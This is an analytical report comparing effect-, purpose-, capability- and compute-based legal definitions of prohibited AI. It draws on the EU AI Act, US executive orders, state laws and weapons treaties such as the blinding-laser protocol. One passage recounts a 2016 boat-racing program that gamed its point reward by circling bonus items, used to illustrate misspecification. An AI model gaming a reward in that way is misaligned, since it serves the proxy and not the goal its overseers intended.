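# Defining Prohibited AI by Harmful Effect or by Technical Capability

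## Four ways a law can say which AI it bans

A law that prohibits or restricts a technology must define what it covers. The law of war has often singled out weapons by the harm they cause, such as permanent blindness or "superfluous injury", meaning suffering beyond what the military purpose requires. Rules on artificial intelligence have more often singled out models by a technical measurement, such as the amount of computation used to train them or their score on a test. The two methods cover different systems, and governments have had to choose between them or combine them in international talks on autonomous weapons, in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and in a series of US executive orders (presidential directives to federal agencies). Disagreements about the choice are partly about AI and partly about what a legal definition is for.

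### Effect, purpose, capability, compute

An effect-based definition identifies the AI a rule covers by the harm that AI causes or is likely to cause. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, uses one for AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The current wording, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies where the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. It covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it didn't intend the distortion.

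A purpose-based definition depends on what the makers designed or intended the technology to do. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Protocol IV, 1995) bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The test is the laser's design, even though the treaty refers to an injury, so a range-finding laser that blinds somebody by accident falls outside that wording. A US rule on American investment in Chinese technology applies a similar test to AI. The clause, as reproduced in Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, covers any AI system "designed to be exclusively used for" military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance ends, and any system whose developer intends such a use.

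The other two kinds rest on measurement. A capability threshold applies a rule to any model that scores above a set level on a test. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Older product law works similarly. US rules limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory tests whether a toy complies.

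A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule covers a model. Lawmakers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, such a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

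*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill, sorts thresholds differently, by what they measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model, the model's own properties, or its impact. Compute belongs under cost, and test scores belong under the model's properties. The impact category differs from an effect-based definition. Its main example is the EU's extra scrutiny of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and a count of users measures reach, which may or may not come with harm.

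### Proxies, and how they go wrong

The EU's legislators chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because they worried about what large models might be able to do. Training compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what legislators are concerned about. An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

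*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest treatment of proxies in AI law. It takes the term "misspecification" from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The program instead learned to score higher by circling endlessly through a patch of bonus items, ramming other boats and sometimes catching fire. The article argues that legal rules fail in the same way when satisfying the proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose.

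A rule can fail to match its purpose in two ways, a distinction the article takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. An over-inclusive rule covers things that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and an under-inclusive rule misses things that its purpose gives reason to cover. The standard example is H.L.A. Hart's imaginary park rule, "no vehicles". If the rule's only aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it also bans vehicles that burn no diesel. If its only aim is to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. Judging how well a definition fits therefore requires knowing its purpose as well as its wording.

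A rule can be useful even if it fits its purpose poorly. Schauer's example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Some people drive safely at 60 and some drive dangerously at 40, but drivers can follow, and police can enforce, a number far more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". Much of the dispute over AI definitions is about the same choice, between a general standard such as "do not cause significant harm" and a numerical limit such as 10^25 FLOP.

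The article's main concern is that AI keeps changing while a compute threshold written into law stays the same. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary machines got faster, the government repeatedly raised the limit, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept much computing power from anyone, but it stayed in force until 2006. According to the article, compute thresholds for AI are likely to become outdated in a similar way. As computation gets cheaper, more and more unremarkable models exceed the threshold, and better training methods also make the models below it more capable. Between 2017 and 2021 the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000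 to $5.

The article's criticism also applies to definitions without numbers, which account for several of the failures it collects. In 1998 the US Congress used a purpose-based definition when it outlawed technology primarily designed to decrypt copyrighted material. The drafters had physical "black boxes" in mind, but these never appeared. Courts instead applied the ban to people who posted computer code online, which raised free-speech problems that nobody in Congress had foreseen. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars described the technology in words, but the description also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it.

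Every case in the collection is a failure, so it shows how proxies fail but offers very little evidence of how often. None of the failed rules was defined by harm alone. The closest example of such a rule is a successful one, the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute. It simply forbids combinations "in restraint of trade" and has lasted since the nineteenth century. But it got its practical meaning from generations of litigation, and a new AI law would start without any.

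The article calls a proxy like compute "almost certainly necessary" for regulating the most advanced models. It recommends stating the rule's purpose in the text so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of it, periodically reviewing whether the proxy still works, and letting agencies change it quickly.

### Bans and triggers

In existing law, the four kinds of definition mostly serve different purposes. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits anyone from selling, putting into service or using the systems on its list. Two more entries, on sexual images made without the subject's consent and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

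Article 51 is a trigger, a condition that sets off duties such as reporting or testing, and does not ban any model. A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may still sell it, but must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern in the American states. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models above 10^26 FLOP whose developers earn at least $500 million a year, and they mainly require the developer to adopt and publish a plan for managing severe risks.

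Executive Order 14409 is even less restrictive. A developer whose model meets the classified threshold may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

One compute threshold does impose a ban, in the investment rule already mentioned. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*, Americans may not make certain investments connected with Chinese companies' development of AI trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold drops to 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Above 10^23 operations, the investor only has to notify the Treasury. The same rule also contains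 a ban based on the AI's purpose. It restricts the investment but does not forbid the Chinese company to train its model. The rule took effect in January 2025 and, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), stays in effect until the Treasury replaces it, which Congress requires by about March 2027.

This difference matters because a trigger that covers a harmless model only makes its developer do unnecessary tests and paperwork, while a ban deprives the public of the model. The objection that a threshold will cover systems that never hurt anyone is therefore serious against a ban but fairly weak against a duty to test. *The California Report* recommends choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose: headcount or revenue to spare small firms, test results to address misuse of a particular skill, or a measure of impact to address large-scale disruption. On that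 approach, Articles 5 and 51 hardly compete, because they have different purposes.

### Two systems under four definitions

Two invented systems illustrate the differences. System A is a sales chatbot, trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, that pressures confused elderly people into ruinous money transfers. System B is a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP that has harmed nobody. For scale, CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP.

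| Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: exploits vulnerable people and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Caught | Not caught, if nothing suggests that such harm is likely |
| Purpose: designed or intended to exploit vulnerable people | Not caught, if its makers wanted only higher sales | Not caught, if its makers wanted a general assistant |
| Tested capability: scores above a set level on a test of cyber skills | Not caught, if it scores low | Caught, if it scores high |
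| Compute: more than 10^25 FLOP in training | Not caught (about a third of the threshold) | Caught (fifty times the threshold) |

The description of the two systems gives enough information to fill in the compute row completely and the effect row almost completely. The purpose and capability rows are conditional because they depend on facts the description leaves out. If an investigator found a message in which the makers of System A told their engineers to look for customers who seem confused, the purpose-based definition would cover the chatbot, even though its treatment of customers had not changed. The capability row depends on the score and on which skill the law names. A law that used a persuasion test might cover System A, but one that used a cyber test would not, however good the system was at wearing people down.

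Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't make the compute definition work for System A. The EU attaches some basic duties to general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP, and if System A counted as one, it would be well above that. Its provider would then have to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy, but neither would protect people's savings.

System B is the harder case. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would clearly be over-inclusive, because it would prohibit a harmless product. If the threshold only triggers a duty to test, over-inclusion is much less clear, because the objection assumes that System B is already known to be safe. It is only known to have done no harm so far, and the purpose of testing is to find out whether it is safe.

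### Where the positions part

The first disagreement is over how well each definition withstands technical change. A FLOP threshold can go out of date within a few years, whereas a ruinous transfer will still be ruinous in twenty, whatever kind of machine talks the customer into it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accept this but still defend compute thresholds. They argue that compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities and is difficult to game, though they concede that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) is a real obstacle. They prefer to use compute as a first filter and then test the capabilities of the models it selects, since test results track risk more closely. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was more critical of compute thresholds in his 2024 veto message, quoted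 by CSIS, which said that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones.

An authority also has to verify compliance without relying on the word of the people it regulates. A maker's purpose is hard to verify because the evidence is in company records and people's heads. Harm leaves victims, but an authority still has to prove that the chatbot caused the transfer. Compute looks much easier to verify, and Arnold and Bernardo point out that when amounts differ by a factor of ten, a developer can usually tell which side of the line it is on. However, the developer is also the one who knows how much compute it used, and they leave open who should measure it.

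Finally, the definitions differ in how early an authority can act. *The California Report* uses "determination time" for the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and measure its impact only after people begin using it. An authority relying on an effect-based definition would ordinarily act against System A only after the first customers had lost money. The words "reasonably likely" in Article 5 allow it to act sooner if it can show that likelihood before anyone is harmed.

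## The case for defining a ban by the injury it prevents

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned dum-dum bullets, which have an exposed lead tip and expand inside the body. They objected to the large wounds, but the ban described how the bullet was made. A manufacturer can get round it by making a permitted bullet travel faster, which can tear a wound just as large. Robin Coupland, a surgeon then at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses this example in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998). He argues that lawyers should consider what a weapon does to people before they consider how it works. A ban on causing such wounds would cover any weapon that inflicts them, however it was made.

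### Superfluous injury, 1868 to 1977

The idea that some injuries are unacceptable even in war entered modern treaty law because of another bullet, one that exploded on impact. The Imperial Russian Army introduced it in 1863 to explode on hitting a hard surface, and in 1867 modified it to explode on contact with something soft, such as a human body. The Tsar saw the danger to all troops and invited other states to a military commission, as Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey recount in *New wars, new weapons?* (2002). The commission led to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its preamble states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons exceed this aim if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable".

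The rule that follows is much narrower. It bans explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The states justified the ban in terms of suffering but defined it by weight, much as the EU's legislators later worried about what AI models could do but set a threshold in FLOP.

The Hague Regulations of 1899, revised in 1907, turned the reasoning of the preamble into a general prohibition. The French text, the only authentic one, forbids arms "propres à causer des maux superflus", or apt to cause superfluous harm. The 1907 English translation instead says "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". "Calculated" refers to the designer's intent, so for seventy years English readers had a rule based on purpose, although the authentic text based it on effect. In 1977 states restored the original sense in Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits weapons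 "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". McClelland (2003) notes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that this later wording is a better rendering of the French.

Deciding whether an injury is superfluous requires comparing the harm with the military need. The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". The rule may therefore prohibit a weapon that maims while permitting one that kills.

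Protocol I to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. A plastic splinter disables a soldier no better than a metal one, but it is harder for a surgeon to find, so the extra suffering gains the attacker nothing. Because the protocol names no material, it covers glass and plastic and would also cover a substance that nobody has invented yet. The word "primary" excludes a mine that has a plastic casing but wounds mainly by blast. This effect-based ban is hard to improve on, though it was also easy to agree on because armies gave up very little by accepting it.

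Somebody also has to apply a general rule about suffering to new weapons, preferably before soldiers carry them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A weapon counts as new for the state acquiring it even if another army has had it for years. McClelland, who carried out these reviews for the British Army, adds that an upgrade can make an old weapon new if it changes what the weapon can do, but not if it only makes the weapon lighter. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) explains that reviewers have to consider only normal or expected use.

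Article 36 obliges governments to consider injuries in advance, but it leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon. Sweden set up a review body in 1974, with lawyers, officers, doctors and weapons engineers among its members. It can warn the government about a weapon but cannot stop production. One state's finding does not bind any other, and most states seem to have made little effort. Coupland counted 147 parties to the protocol in 1998. In 2006 the ICRC could name six countries that had shown it the rules for their reviews, including the United States, which was not a party.

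### How a ban on blinding became a ban on a kind of laser

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of battlefield lasers against people illegal, on the ground that it caused superfluous injury. A few states that were interested in the weapons opposed it, and most of the others took the idea for science fiction. The fullest account of what came next is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who was present and wanted the ban.

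The ICRC held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. At the first, they considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture blinding lasers and whether the lasers would actually blind people. Laser engineers and eye specialists then studied the technical and medical details. At the third meeting, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban were arguing that a soldier would rather lose an eye to a laser than die from a bullet, and that common battlefield wounds could be as bad as blindness. At the last meeting, 37 government officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed over whether the rule on superfluous injury already outlawed blinding by laser, but the vast majority thought a specific treaty advisable.

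The dispute over blinding lasers is a problem for anyone who would rely on a general effect-based standard. US military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding a soldier, even permanently, was lawful under the rule against "superfluous injury". Human Rights Watch applied the same rule in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) and concluded the opposite. By its estimate, half of the wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, whereas a soldier with a destroyed retina stays blind, and sight supplies 80 to 90 percent of a person's sensory stimulation. It also rejected the argument that blinding was a humane alternative to killing, because it expected the enemy to blind soldiers first and then shoot them. Both sides accepted that the lasers could blind, but they disagreed about how to weigh that injury, and the wording of the rule could not settle the disagreement.

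The obvious solution was to define the ban by the injury. In August 1994, when governments were preparing a conference to review the CCW, Sweden proposed to ban laser beams used "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging eyesight. The ICRC's proposal began more simply, with "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." It deliberately left out intention and foreseeability, and it covered blinding by any means. Of the thirteen countries that spoke, twelve approved of a ban on using lasers to blind. But when the talks turned to wording, several of them said they could not accept a ban on blinding weapons that did not specify the type of weapon, and the purely effect-based text went no further.

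In January 1995 the chair of the preparatory talks circulated a compromise in three articles. The first prohibited the use of laser beams "of a nature to cause permanent blindness" against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. The second prohibited laser weapons "primarily designed" to blind, and the third exempted blinding as a side effect of legitimate use. The draft thus used both kinds of definition, since the first article borrowed its language from the rule on superfluous injury and the second was based on design. France and Britain worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could face war crimes charges. The United States opposed any protocol.

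Two products changed opinion about blinding lasers. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised its power "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant" in a sales leaflet. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a device for jamming enemy optics, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon now prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", meaning eyesight without binoculars or gunsights.

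The day before, the army had signed a contract for fifty of its laser rifles, and Human Rights Watch suspected that somebody had worded the new policy to protect them. The Pentagon still cancelled the programme in October. The reversal did not come from a new view of the law. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that, "whether legal or not", blinding made many people uncomfortable and met no identifiable military requirement.

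### What Protocol IV prohibits

The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. The protocol has four short substantive articles, and delegates argued over nearly every phrase in them.

Article 1, which follows Perry's wording, prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", the British would have preferred "primarily", and the Americans said that "specifically" covered weapons that had blinding as one of several functions. The ICRC urged the delegations to write the American reading into the text, which is why the article continues "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Those words keep a manufacturer from escaping the ban by adding a second use,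 but the test is still what the designers built the weapon to do.

Article 2, by contrast, applies to any laser system, whatever its designers intended. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people. The chair's draft had prohibited the act of blinding, but Britain and the United States insisted on a duty for states instead, so that soldiers would not risk prosecution. The German delegation replied that the concern should be for potential victims of blinding, not potential war criminals, but its view did not prevail.

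Article 3 exempts blinding that is "incidental or collateral" to legitimate military use. A late addition, which critics disliked most, extends the exemption to lasers used against optical equipment. A laser fired at a soldier looking through binoculars burns the retina without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so the exemption cannot excuse it. Arkin reads the protocol as prohibiting only lasers used against the naked eye. Arkin's reading seems closer to the text, because a weapon built solely to blind people through their gunsights falls outside Article 1 regardless of the exemption.

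Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, measured with both eyes on the Snellen scale, which is used for opticians' letter charts. A person at 20/200 sees at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. The United States wanted a figure so that states could establish whether somebody had violated the protocol, and proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury. Professor Marshall, a specialist on laser damage, told delegates that acuity was the wrong measure because it reflects blur, such as that caused by cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates knew that the scale was a poor fit but kept it because no other measure had international recognition.

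An effect-based definition still needs proxies, because lawyers who have to prove the injury need something to measure. They may end up using a measure designed for a different disease.

Article 1 bans weapons by their purpose, while the precautions in Article 2 and the definition of blindness in Article 4 depend on effect. Oddly, an army can therefore comply even if its range-finders blind a hundred people, as long as it took every feasible precaution, but it breaks the treaty if it fires a laser built to blind and misses. The protocol also does not restrict production or provide for inspections. It was still a notable step because, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the law of war had never before banned both the use and the transfer of a specific weapon.

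### The attempt to measure superfluous injury

Coupland thought the delegates in Vienna had repeated the mistake of 1899 by prohibiting a technology instead of an effect. He had already begun work on an alternative in *The Effect of Weapons* (1996), which used the records of 17,068 war-wounded patients to measure what weapons do to people. The ICRC developed this into the SIrUS project, short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", with a database that grew to 26,636 patients.

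The method was to establish what ordinary bullets, shells and bombs do, and then to treat that as a baseline for every other weapon. Coupland counted only effects that follow foreseeably from a weapon's design. If a sniper aims at heads, more of the victims die, but that is because of the sniper and not the rifle. A buried mine that goes off under a foot takes off the foot or the leg whoever laid it, and Coupland therefore put the injury down to the design. He and his colleagues proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design foreseeably leads to any one of the following:

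- a specific disease, a specific abnormal physical or psychological state, a specific and permanent disability, or a specific disfigurement;
- death in the field for more than 25 percent of those hit, or death in hospital for more than 5 percent;
- grade 3 wounds, the largest class in the Red Cross system for grading wounds;
- effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The figures came from hospital patients. Of the 3,157 with fragment wounds, 8.3 percent had a grade 3 wound, as did 9.9 percent of the 5,138 with bullet wounds. Among patients who reached hospital within a day, 4.0 percent of those hit by fragments died, as did 4.6 percent of those hit by bullets. Blinding lasers meet the first and fourth criteria, and exploding bullets meet the third. According to Coupland, every weapon that states had already prohibited meets at least one criterion. With these criteria,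 a lawyer reviewing a new weapon would no longer have to argue about whether it is abhorrent.

States did not want the project. Some of the criticism was medical and concerned the wound grades. One could add that a limit of 5 percent leaves little room above a measured 4.6 percent, and that a hospital's death rate depends partly on the hospital. According to McClelland, "the greatest unease" came from the legal objection that the criteria ignored military necessity. Nobody can call an injury superfluous without considering military necessity, the objection went, so the project had supplied "only half the equation". The US government also thought that judging the legality of weapons was a job for states, not the ICRC.

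The legal objection is correct under the law as the International Court of Justice stated it. A baseline can show that an injury is unusual, but an unusual injury may still be no worse than a military purpose requires. In 1999 the ICRC accepted the point and recast its criteria as questions. A state would establish whether a weapon had any of these effects by design, weigh them against its military usefulness, and then consider whether another lawful weapon could serve the same purpose. This closed the gap but removed what had made the project attractive, because the outcome no longer depended on a numerical test and the final decision returned to the government that wanted the weapon.

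In January 2001 the ICRC presented the SIrUS project to experts from about twenty states, including China, Russia and the United States (Daoust, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*, 2001). Daoust and colleagues report that the experts did not broadly accept the specific proposals, and the ICRC let the project lapse. The procedural work continued, and the ICRC's 2006 guide grew out of the same meeting. The ICRC now asks states to include health considerations in their reviews and to examine especially closely any weapons whose effects are unfamiliar to medical staff.

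This is a discouraging precedent for anyone drafting an AI law. Bodily wounds are among the easiest harms to measure, and the ICRC had tens of thousands of records, yet states would not accept a numerical threshold. It is hard to see what the baseline would be for ruined savings or a wrongly refused visa.

### The same argument applied to AI

The case for judging AI by its effects begins with people whom small systems have already hurt. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, makes this case in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), speaking for a human rights tradition that is wary of compute thresholds. Her main example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a fairly simple algorithm with modest computing needs to flag likely benefits fraud from personal details such as income and dual nationality. The algorithm discriminated against minorities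 and poor families. People it wrongly flagged faced unjust debt collection and family separation, and some died by suicide. Van der Geest also imagines an immigration office that screens asylum claims with a small language model. One bad answer could leave an applicant without protection, and the model would fall below every compute threshold in force.

She concludes that the risk depends on how an institution uses a system, on whom, and with what oversight. In his 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom had made a narrower version of this point about small, specialised models. The EU's new bans on AI-made sexual images also fit the argument, since they apply regardless of how much computation went into the model.

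The Dutch case is a decisive objection to a law that consists only of a compute threshold, but a weaker one to a threshold that sits beside a list of prohibited practices, as in the EU. Van der Geest would keep compute thresholds, with FLOP as "one input among many", together with capability tests, assessments of real-world impact and specific requirements for fields such as health care and criminal justice. She proposes a regulatory framework rather than a ban, and she uses harm to decide where regulators should look.

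A ban defined by injury can also leave useful technology alone, which the laser case shows better than the benefits system does. In a statement of September 1995, Perry called lasers "absolutely vital" to the American military, which used them to find ranges and guide weapons, and added that more accurate weapons spare civilians. Negotiators could have tried to limit the power or wavelength of a beam, but no delegation suggested a technical description of the weapon, and the ICRC thought that attempting one would be extremely difficult and would delay the treaty. A technical limit might not have worked anyway, because it would have banned useful lasers along with cruel ones. Human Rights Watch, which wanted the strictest possible ban, conceded that some range-finders hardly differ in specification from laser weapons and that the distinction lay in "function, mission, and intent".

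If that carries over to AI, a laboratory may train and study a model of any size as long as nobody is hurt or likely to be hurt. The ban would not cover System B, the very large model that has harmed no one, or a biologist's model that needed an enormous amount of computation. People who believe that training a sufficiently capable model is itself dangerous will see this as a defect. An effect-based ban can address their concern only if it covers likely harm, and then someone must show that the harm is likely.

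The main objection is that a rule about harm applies only after someone has been harmed. Nobody could have cited the ruin of Dutch families as a reason to stop the algorithm before it happened. A legislator might tolerate this delay when the harm is small and reversible, but a ban that applies only after there are victims is close to useless against the catastrophes that worry many supporters of compute thresholds.

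States adopted Protocol IV before any army had blinding lasers in large numbers, and they did so because of an injury they expected. *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law* (ICRC, 1998) describes the lasers as having been "on the verge of large-scale production". Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first prohibition since 1868 of a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield, though that claim is slightly too strong. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War went blind immediately after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker through his range-finder, and that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims. US military medical intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had also injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, and British warships carried a laser dazzle sight in the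 early 1980s.

They could do so because the injury followed from the design. An eye specialist who knows the energy of a beam can say what it will do to a retina before it is used in a war. Some AI systems are similarly predictable. If a company builds an app to undress people in photographs, a regulator can tell what it does by running it once. The Dutch algorithm is a mixed case. A reviewer could have objected to dual nationality as a sign of fraud just by reading the list of inputs, though hardly anyone could have foreseen the suicides. A general-purpose model is closer to Coupland's rifle, whose victims depend on who is holding it. Its design does not determine whether it writes a school lesson or a fraudulent letter.

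The words "specifically designed" in Article 1 also helped secure the early ban, so the ban came in time partly because of the protocol's purpose-based wording. The ICRC's sentence about blinding might have worked equally well, but states refused to sign it.

The more the harm depends on context, as van der Geest argues it does, the less anyone can predict it from the system alone, and the less useful Protocol IV is as an example. Her essay does not resolve this tension. Article 36 offers a partial solution, because it treats a weapon as new for each state that acquires it. A similar duty for AI would apply to the tax office or the immigration service as well as the developer, and each would have to assess the likely injuries from its own use before switching the system on. Van der Geest's impact assessments could serve that purpose if they were required before use. They would have the same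 weakness as Article 36, though, since the body doing the assessment would already have decided that it wanted the system.

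## The case for defining by computing power or tested capability

Because the harm from a general-purpose model is hard to predict, supporters of technical definitions want the law to identify a model by something an authority can find out about the model itself. Some choose its training compute, and others its test scores. Many writers would use both, so the two arguments are easy to confuse. Compute is an input, while a test score is a result, which is closer to what legislators worry about but much harder to determine precisely.

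### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most large language models, this formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. The computer uses two to multiply by the parameter and add up the results, and about four more to work backwards through the model and find out how the parameter should change.

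Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. That is 63 percent of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 6 percent of the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36 percent of the state threshold. The smaller model would also pass 10^25 if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

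The European Commission (2025) explains how to count the computation used in training in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One model in its worked examples has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3×10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another model is six times as large but took about half as much computation. The annex also gives a method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By this method, an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s running at half that speed, took about 10^23 FLOP.

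Deciding which computation to count is harder than the multiplication. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the computation for all 100. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count. Neither does the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer used for distillation. That exclusion is generous, since most of the new model's ability may have come from the parent. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Adding 30 percent to the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model gives 8.2×10^24, which is still below 10^25.

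### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of compute by linking it to danger. Models trained with more compute generally have lower loss, meaning they predict data better, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws". Models with lower loss tend to perform better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage because people can misuse them for worse things and more people come to rely on them.

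Compute is only loosely related to a model's skills and to the danger it poses. A skill can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Supporters of a compute threshold prefer it despite its drawbacks, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate compute easily, and can estimate it before training because developers plan such expensive runs in advance. A company that rents out chips can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could lower its model's score on a particular test with very little loss of real ability, but using less compute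 with the same methods produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and others, makes much the same case. It adds that, under existing law, a court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen an injury could treat a very large amount of training compute as a sign of how risky the model was. It also records early support from the industry. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be "the best option on offer today".

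These writers would all use compute to select models for closer examination, not to settle what a company may do with them. Pistillo and colleagues call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and less final the duties it triggers should be. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions could come before the results, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological risk in detail. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI rules, such as those on discrimination in hiring and public services, should not depend on compute at all. They would therefore leave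 the Dutch benefits algorithm to other rules, so it is not a counterexample to their argument.

Transformer's opinion article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if governments gave up compute thresholds, they would have to require tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which OpenAI or Google could afford far more easily than a startup could. The article concedes that a compute threshold would miss some dangerous small models. Its argument depends on the tests staying expensive, because governments could require cheap tests of every developer.

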